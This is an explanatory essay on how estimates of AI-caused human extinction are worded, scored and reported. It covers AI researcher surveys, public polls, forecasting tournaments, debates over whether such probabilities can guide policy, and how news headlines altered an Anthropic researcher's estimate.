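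Another reader suspected that people were not picturing extinction. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, a loss of about 99.99994% of the world's 8 billion people. A disaster that killed 99% would still leave 80 million survivors. The reader proposed asking about several intermediate losses to see whether people's estimates fall as the number of survivors does.

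Two years later, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) that she knew of only one observation of the "1 in X" effect. Grace leads a large survey of AI researchers at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. She added that even if others repeated the result, they would still have to show that the lower answers were the more reliable ones. That is fair, because the "1 in X" format doesn't in itself make answers more reliable. But it remains unclear which of the public's two answers, if either, should count as their estimate.

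### The same question in four versions

The AI Impacts survey tested different wordings on people who knew the field. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Each person was randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nearly everyone also received a broader question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The means and medians below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

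| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
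| An "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The first three groups add up to 2,637 people, or 95% of the sample. People who look only at the 655 answers to the third question sometimes wrongly conclude that three-quarters of the respondents refused to discuss extinction.

The second question drew the highest answers, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all of them together. Naming a vivid cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 edition of the survey found the same pattern. But the doubled median exaggerates the effect. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as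 half of all respondents say 10% or more. Here that share rose only from 47% to 51%.

The fourth question, by contrast, produced a mean of only 9%, lower than its wording would suggest. "Extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI will exist. Almost everyone received both kinds of question, so the respondents were largely the same. The mean was probably lower because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Someone who answers 20% when asked about one outcome may give a lower number when four others also need a share.

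Wording had a far stronger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Combining the two gave 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. But only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the one about occupations came after questions on particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

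Some critics object to asking about extinction at all, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported their complaint that questions framed around it promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts has some good evidence that its respondents weren't simply following a hint or a prior interest. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. These findings make it implausible that people already worried about AI produced the result. They are weaker evidence against the critics' complaint, because people who have never thought about a subject are the most likely to take a cue from the question.

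AI Impacts also gives three reasons why the researchers' 5% can't be a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. Someone who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many others entered 10% or 50%, which they are unlikely to have meant as tiny. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. The third reason is the strongest. The first would have applied equally to the college graduates, whose median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, but who went on to say 1 in 15 million.

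AI Impacts concedes that the phrase about disempowerment is a weakness. It was meant to include futures in which humanity is effectively finished although some people are still alive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and some respondents' written comments suggest that it may be a small part. A headline that shortens the question to "extinction" describes a narrower event than the one respondents were asked about.

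These figures reflect what researchers thought in 2023, before three years of rapid progress. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon".

When the organisers of the Harvard University event borrowed the first of these questions in 2026, they also changed how people could answer. The researchers had been free to type any number, but the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Five of the seven ranges were above 20%, and the middle one, 40 to 60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip". People who are unsure may well choose the middle of such a list. Someone who put the probability at 4% had to choose "Under 5%", as did someone who put it at 1 in 30 million.

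The organisers' instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" probably raised the answers too, much as the business-as-usual assumption did in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody has measured how much the ranges and the instruction each contributed to the audience's high median.

### A share of people reported as a probability

Even the answers to a well-worded question can mislead the public if whoever reports them misremembers the question. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced early results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It claimed that the average expert saw a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would be "rapid", with AI writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compressing years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance that it would be "slow".

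The institute had described three scenarios, called slow, moderate and rapid, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would pick each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore a forecast of how other forecasters would vote, and the institute had not asked for either probability.

The two numbers agree only if every panellist is sure to judge correctly. One critic's example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks that if progress is rapid, the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid", and that if it isn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" by mistake. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

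0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

A respondent who believes the probability is 23% should answer 36% if the panel leans towards "rapid". Her answer should differ from her belief even if the panel has no such lean. If the panel has a 10% chance of error in either direction, she should answer 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.10 = 28%.

That example treats the panel as casting a single vote, but the real question asked for a share of its members. If the expert expects 90% of them to pick "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% in any other, the average share she expects is again 36%. Her best answer depends on how the institute scores her. LEAP uses a squared-error rule, under which the best answer is the average. Under a rule that counts the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer is the median, which is 20%, because she thinks there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%.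 The same belief could therefore properly produce an answer of 20%, 23% or 36%.

The calculation also works in reverse. An expert who made the same assumptions about the panel and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.20 ≈ 0.23). If the panel erred 10% of the time in either direction, the belief would be about 16%. Neither figure should replace the published 23%, because many panellists probably didn't answer the question the institute set. The description of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of the question. At least one superforecaster later admitted giving a simple probability of rapid progress.

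Because panellists had to choose the "best match", a world in which AI fell well short of writing prize-winning novels would still count as "rapid" if it resembled that scenario more than the moderate one. The "slow" scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, but panellists who expected less than that still had to choose it because the list had no lower option.

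The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Its staff defended the question itself, saying they need one they can score. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panellists who said it was. Ezra Karger added that a forecaster who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what their colleagues will say.

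The critic replied that the format can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. A person who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panellists will choose at random. The simplest remedy would be to ask both an unscored question about the chance of rapid progress and a scored one about the vote. Karger also considered the effect on the report small, since this was one of 18 questions and each of the main findings had other support. That is a reasonable defence of the report, but journalists would be most likely to quote the chance of rapid progress, and the institute had put that figure in its own announcement.

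### Order and answer options in opinion polls

Most public polls offer a list of answers instead of asking for an exact percentage, and the list affects the results. In 2013 Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries about the chance that humans would be wiped out within 100 years. The lowest option was 1 in 100, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", and 24% of people chose a probability of at least 50%. In a 2018 survey, 395 Americans typed a percentage into a blank space, and 13% gave at least 50%. The samples differed, so the options may not explain the whole gap. The 2018 survey also randomly varied the verb, and "go extinct" and "be wiped out" produced no significant difference, so the answer format appears to matter more than small changes in wording.

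The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) cites an earlier survey in which Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. A newspaper could report either as what Americans think. The median is about seven times the college graduates' 2% for the same event and deadline.

Asking people to choose among dangers also affects the results. When pollsters asked Americans to name the single most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities, the polling company YouGov has repeatedly let people pick up to three causes. Someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous, but less so than nuclear weapons, would not pick AI in the first kind of poll but might in the second.

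In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults about AI on its own, and 46% were concerned that it would end the human race (19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned). Critics objected to the order of the questions. Before asking about this concern, the poll asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether people supported a pause in AI development. The question about the pause mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

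YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens within the month. It dropped the question about intelligence, asked about a pause after the extinction questions instead of before them, and listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction. Respondents could also say that AI could not possibly end humanity. 10% did, and only the rest were asked how concerned they were. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%, the same as in the first poll.

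The match is reassuring, but several things changed at once, as they did in the "1 in X" survey. Removing the warning about profound risks should have lowered concern, while opening with questions about the end of humanity may have raised it, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The second poll also had a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it could have missed a small effect.

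Naming a cause did raise concern in the second poll. Before being asked about particular threats, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned that AI would end it, 53% a pandemic and 66% nuclear weapons. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be worried about the end of humanity, so the first figure ought to be the highest. YouGov treats this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. The AI researchers made a similar mistake when they gave loss of control a higher probability than all AI-caused extinction. The poll's 3-point difference between the general question and the AI question is too small to rule out chance.

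YouGov also tested the question about a six-month pause by randomly giving each person in the second poll one of three wordings. The question alone drew 57% support. The original wording, which cited the fears of more than 1,000 technology leaders, drew 61%, and a version that added their critics' arguments drew 60%. With only about 333 people per version, differences of this size could easily be chance. In an earlier poll, soon after the leaders published their letter, the original wording had drawn 69%. That is 8 points higher than in the second poll, twice the largest gap between the three versions.

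## Why a probability of extinction is hard to check

Careful wording helps researchers learn what people believe about extinction, but not whether those beliefs are accurate. People score ordinary forecasts once they know the outcome.

### Scoring a weather forecaster

Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 50 different days. If it rains on about 10 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at 20%. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) uses the same example and specifies that the forecast should match the frequency of rain over a long period. Rain on any one of those days would prove very little, because a 20% forecast allows for rain.

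A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything specific about tomorrow's weather. In a town where it rains 30 days in every 100, someone who says 30% every morning is calibrated. A better forecaster might say 60% on 40 of those days and 10% on the other 60, with rain on 24 of the first group and 6 of the second. Both are calibrated, but only the second forecaster helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

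The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.7² = 0.49 on each wet day and 0.3² = 0.09 on each dry day, for an average of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for the better forecaster.

If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from unavoidable chance and the second from the forecaster's error. The total is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that the first term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Over many questions, the difference between two people's scores therefore shows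 who is more accurate, even though nobody learns the true probabilities.

### One event that nobody could record

Extinction can happen only once, forecasts usually set deadlines decades away, and nobody would be left to check them if it happened. Survival would tell us little about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the evidence favours the second person by 99% to 90%, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had found them equally credible would then trust the second over the first by about 52% to 48%.

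Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 32 independent survivals, because 1.1³¹ is 19.2 and 1.1³² is 21.1. At 75 years each, that is 2,400 years. The forecasts of the tournament's experts and superforecasters are even harder to tell apart. Their medians of 3% and 0.38% give odds of only 1.03 to 1 per survival, and reaching 20 to 1 would take 113 survivals. Checking every year instead of waiting until 2100 doesn't help, because the yearly ratios multiply to the same total.

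Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the person who said 10% by 10 to 1, but nobody would be left to use it. Every record that people can consult will therefore show that extinction has not happened, and a forecaster who always says 0% will have a perfect Brier score on every such record. A cash prize for accuracy in 2100 would have the same flaw, because only survivors could collect it. The most profitable answer would be 0%, whatever the forecaster believed.

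Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that the truth may not lie between the experts' figure and the superforecasters', though readers tend to assume it does. Both groups' estimates could be far too high if people can't tell 1% from one in a million. They could also be too low, since some of the most worried specialists may not have joined because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. But Karger also knew of three superforecasters who declined because they thought the risks were too small to be interesting, and their absence would have raised that group's figure.

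### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In 2024 the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk. They don't object to using the estimates in academic work or private decisions, but they think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification they can examine. If a government stopped a company from releasing an AI model openly because of a 10% risk of extinction, the company could reasonably ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible answers and reject all of them.

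One way to support a probability estimate is to count how often similar events have happened. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the choice of records might change the result by about 20%, which is accurate enough for insurance. Choosing similar events is harder in politics. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency changes. For AI, people have tried comparisons to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are forecasters' main uncertainties.

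Forecasters can sometimes use a model when there are no past cases. No human has witnessed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Using data from nuclear weapons tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. Models of AI usually start from a guess about how much computation the human brain performs and assume that an AI would need roughly as much. Even if both assumptions were right, the models would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

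The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range among people who had spent months on the subject. Their written reasons contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster. They suggested, for example, that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

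Superforecasters' record on other questions may not be a good reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them to someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious bearing on aliens.

Published figures may also be too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and giving a high probability of extinction can signal commitment to the AI safety community. Scoring rules may also push estimates up, because the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens. Even an honest forecaster may report a number that misrepresents a typical guess. Someone who thinks the true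 risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure.

Such differences matter when a government uses the probabilities to calculate expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction corresponds to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. The first figure could seem to justify halting AI development, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be extremely unwise to do that based on a guess.

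### Whether scoring can expose exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can have a good record on everyday questions and still exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million risk a probability of 1%. They calculate that F and G would each need to answer around a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect such exaggeration.

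That conclusion is too strong, because F and G answer different questions in the example, and luck in the outcomes then outweighs F's small average advantage. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out. F's average advantage under the Brier score is 0.01³/3 per question, and the variance of the difference between their scores is about 0.01⁴/3. The tournament would therefore need about 2.7 × 3/0.01², or 81,000, questions, where 2.7 is the square of the 1.645 standard errors that a 95% chance requires. F and G would differ on only about 810 of these, the ones with true probabilities below 1%. An organiser who asked only about such rare events could therefore tell F from G with some 800 questions.

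In the same interview, Karger described research in which people estimate small risks whose size is already roughly known, such as the chance that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate small probabilities than others. Researchers could use such questions to identify people who habitually answer 1% for much smaller risks, and perhaps correct for it. But the results can't show that someone who is accurate about lightning will also be accurate about AI, so the objection about aliens still applies.

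### Replies

Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events earlier in 2024, in a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten titled *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Part of his argument is that words are vaguer than numbers, as Lina Khan's answer showed. If engineers may call a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" without a formal model, he sees no reason to stop them from saying whether they mean 5% or 25%.

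Alexander's strongest evidence is that some people are demonstrably good at estimating the chances of one-off events. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives a president a 17% chance of being impeached, it has no frequency to base the number on. Yet events that the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used its numbers would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If someone insists that these aren't real probabilities, Alexander offers to call them "shmrobabilities" and use them in the same way.

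Alexander accepts that people should be less confident in their probabilities about AI than in those about impeachment, but thinks a number is still the best way to state a weakly held opinion. He says that someone who knows nothing should answer 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The 50% depends on dividing the future into "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't". Dividing it into extinction, disempowerment and neither would give each a third. But he is right that people know something relevant to the question.

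Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that it is reasonable in principle to give a probability to a unique event. They object to using extinction estimates in policy. Samotsvety's record of forecasting impeachments doesn't answer that objection, because people could see how those events turned out.

Karger's more practical reply is that officials who hold hearings on the dangers of AI already assume the risk is above zero and large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. An unstated estimate still affects their decisions, and nobody can challenge it. He compares recording these estimates to forecasting inflation, on which economists have surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s. The comparison supports recording beliefs and tracking how they change, though inflation forecasters also learn within a year or so how wrong they were.

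A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, that probabilities let outsiders track who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true of progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. But they warn that a question precise enough to score may miss what people care about. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

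A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that its conclusion, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, is itself a prediction about that risk. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, they can't be confident in this prediction either. They also declined to consider reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible rule for a government, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

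The two sides disagree less about what a government should do. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Karger suggests working through a decision twice, once with the experts' number and once with the superforecasters', and being cautious if the answer changes. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, applied this test to whether faster science is worth the danger from engineered viruses. When he counted only deaths short of the collapse of civilisation, faster science was worthwhile on either group's forecasts. When he included extinction, the experts' implied annual risk was about 140 times the superforecasters', and the answer could depend on which group he believed.

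### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Another objection is that even a correct probability can be the wrong thing to know. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about extreme events, argued that single forecasts are unsuitable for dangers such as pandemics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, and two colleagues replied in 2022. According to their opponents, they argued that forecasting tournaments can give useful information about extreme risks, and that there is no need to choose between probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes and a full picture of possible losses.

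Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a formula for the expected loss from events above a threshold K. If P(x) is the probability that a loss exceeds x, the expected loss is K × P(K) plus the sum (strictly, the integral) of P(x) over every x above K. Multiplying the threshold by the probability of exceeding it leaves out the second term, which can be much larger than the first.

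If there is a 1% chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people, multiplying the two numbers gives 10,000 expected deaths. But this counts every such pandemic as killing exactly a million, and the full figure depends on how quickly larger pandemics become less likely. In the standard model, the probability of more than x deaths is proportional to x to the power −α, which multiplies the simple figure by α/(α − 1). The result is 20,000 if α is 2 and 110,000 if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the expected number of deaths has no finite value, and Taleb and colleagues put α for pandemics and wars well below 1. A low α also magnifies errors in probability. If α is 0.5, a tenfold error in a probability leads to a hundredfold error in the estimated size of an event with that probability.

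Taleb and his colleagues therefore doubt that better probabilities help anyone make decisions. They ask what a military planner would do differently if the chance of conflict in the South China Sea were 17% rather than 15%. Tetlock's side had challenged Taleb to publish the performance of his investment strategy for extreme events. Taleb and his colleagues replied that a single trading record can't settle a mathematical point, but the same objection applies to the question they asked next, which was why superforecasters weren't rich if they were so good.

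The mathematical point is sound, but it applies less to extinction than to most disasters, because extinction has a fixed death toll, at least among people now alive. A global catastrophe, with its threshold of 10% of the population, could kill at most ten times as many people as the threshold implies. A change in the probability can also be a useful warning. If the relative likelihood of small and large pandemics stays the same, doubling the chance of crossing the threshold doubles the expected deaths. Taleb and colleagues are right that this fails when those relative likelihoods change, since severe events can become both rarer and deadlier.

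Tetlock addressed the claim that unpredictable shocks make forecasting pointless in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), written with Karger and Atanasov. The three accept that accuracy may fall quickly as forecasts look further ahead, and take this as a reason to find out how far ahead people can forecast. They expect the most useful forecasters to be those who revise short-range estimates quickly, and think that even forecasters who can see only a few years ahead could help governments act in time. This lends little support to a probability of extinction by 2100.

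### Predicting other people's forecasts

The same report recommends reciprocal scoring, which judges forecasts against something organisers can check at once instead of the unknown outcome. Organisers split skilled forecasters at random into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If the teams can't communicate and each expects the other to work hard, the best strategy is to estimate the truth, because the other team should be doing the same. Karger and his co-authors call the result a "silver-standard" measure, as opposed to the gold standard of real outcomes. The tournament used a version of reciprocal scoring, and success at it is called intersubjective accuracy there.

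*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or no scoring. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were clearly more accurate than those without scoring. They were slightly less accurate than those under ordinary scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring works in some settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. The review is more cautious about the Covid-19 study, which could only demonstrate the procedure because its outcome was unobservable.

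Clancy reports how far estimates of extinction differed between the tournament participants who predicted others' forecasts best and those who did so worst.

| Accuracy at predicting others' forecasts | Superforecasters: extinction from any cause by 2100 | Experts: extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Least accurate fifth | 7% | 32% |

The gap is about 18-fold among superforecasters and 29-fold among experts. Clancy thinks people who can predict their opponents' answers plausibly understand their arguments best, and counts this as a reason to trust the lower numbers.

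Much of the pattern could have arisen without any difference in understanding. Suppose everyone assumes that other people think as they do, and the group's median estimate is 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.4% misses the median by 0.6 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 30% misses by 29 points and ranks near the bottom. That ranking would be the same if the true risk were 30%. Since estimates can't go below zero, those far from a low median are nearly always above it. The same assumption would explain Karger and colleagues' finding that the most worried participants overestimated everyone else's worry.

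The scores therefore show who knows the group's opinion and can reveal who misjudges how unusual their own views are, but they can't show whether the group is right. The 2022 report acknowledges that teams may agree because they share a misconception. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that repeating the exercise may worsen the problem, because forecasters can now look up the published medians and copy them. Estimates would then move closer together without anyone having learned more about AI.

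Clancy also looked for signs of general pessimism in the tournament's question about natural disasters such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar flares. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that, before 2100, such a disaster would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with supervolcanoes, so the 14-fold gap suggests that some people are more pessimistic about disasters in general. The gap doesn't show which group is wrong, but Clancy suspects it is the experts, because pessimists may be drawn to studying catastrophe, while superforecasters lose points if they are too optimistic in general.

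Clancy found one small check on specialists' record with a related danger, biological attacks. A 2014 report had asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to carry out such attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates added up to 1.23 attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their high estimates to 5.4, and one attack seems to have happened. If attacks were independent and 2.75 was the correct number to expect, there would still be one or none about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the experts exaggerated. Clancy also calls the evidence scant, though taking everything together he puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four.

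### The first answers from the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

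The equal overall scores hide a large difference on AI. Both groups underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters did so by more.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
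| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than humanity's survival to 2100 could give either side. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence, because the same burst of progress drove all four results. The experts also forecast the Olympiad result poorly. They gave it a probability of 8.6%, which earns a Brier score of 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

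*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters made the same mistake, underestimating progress on the MATH benchmark. It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters can learn from their errors, but treats extending such records to distant questions as an unsolved problem.

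On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress, and here the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well when unlikely events don't happen or quantities change slowly, as was the case for many of the questions. Extending a trend is much less useful for forecasting extinction because there is no trend to extend.

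Accuracy on the short-range questions did not show whose view of extinction was right. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Karger had expected an unclear result because people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't had made similar short-range forecasts, and an outcome can't favour either of two people who predicted the same thing.

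The results do weaken one reason for a low estimate, the expectation that AI would advance slowly. AI advanced much faster than the superforecasters expected, so anyone who gave extinction 0.38% for that reason should reconsider. But a mathematics medal gives little reason to change an estimate that already assumed rapid progress and was low because the forecaster thought people would keep control of AI.

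More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91).

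## How one estimate changed in the news

Evan Hubinger estimated in a short public post that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Readers can check how accurately the news repeated his estimate by comparing the coverage with the post, although it is too early to judge the estimate itself.

### The two posts

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, in a thread quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. The thread contained no probability, and even someone who puts the chance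 at 0.1% can truthfully say that AI "could" kill everyone.

At Anthropic, Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend. He replied within hours, when it was still 8 September in California but already the 9th in London, so news reports differ on the date. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

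Hubinger's estimate is more complete than most offhand ones because he named the event, the deadline and whose belief it was. He didn't say how firmly he held the belief or what he assumed governments and companies would do. He gave a lower limit instead of a best guess, so "over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

### What the headlines changed

Many articles quoted the post correctly but altered it in the headline or opening line, which is all that some readers see. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* stayed close to the original, as did *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* on a San Francisco news site (Maxwell, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) combined three employees' warnings. Turkey's public broadcaster made larger changes in TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları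 öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, as did the British weekly Eastern Eye in *Why are companies unable to do anything*. Two technology sites confused the speakers, in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) and *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026). The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport blamed the whole company in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

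| Headline or opening line | Probability | Deadline | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Over 10% | Within the next decade | Hubinger's, "personally" |
| CBS News | More than 10% | None | An Anthropic researcher's |
| Maxwell | 10% | Within 10 years | An Anthropic researcher's |
| Axios | None | This decade | Three Anthropic researchers' |
| TRT Haber | More than 10% | None | Nobody's |
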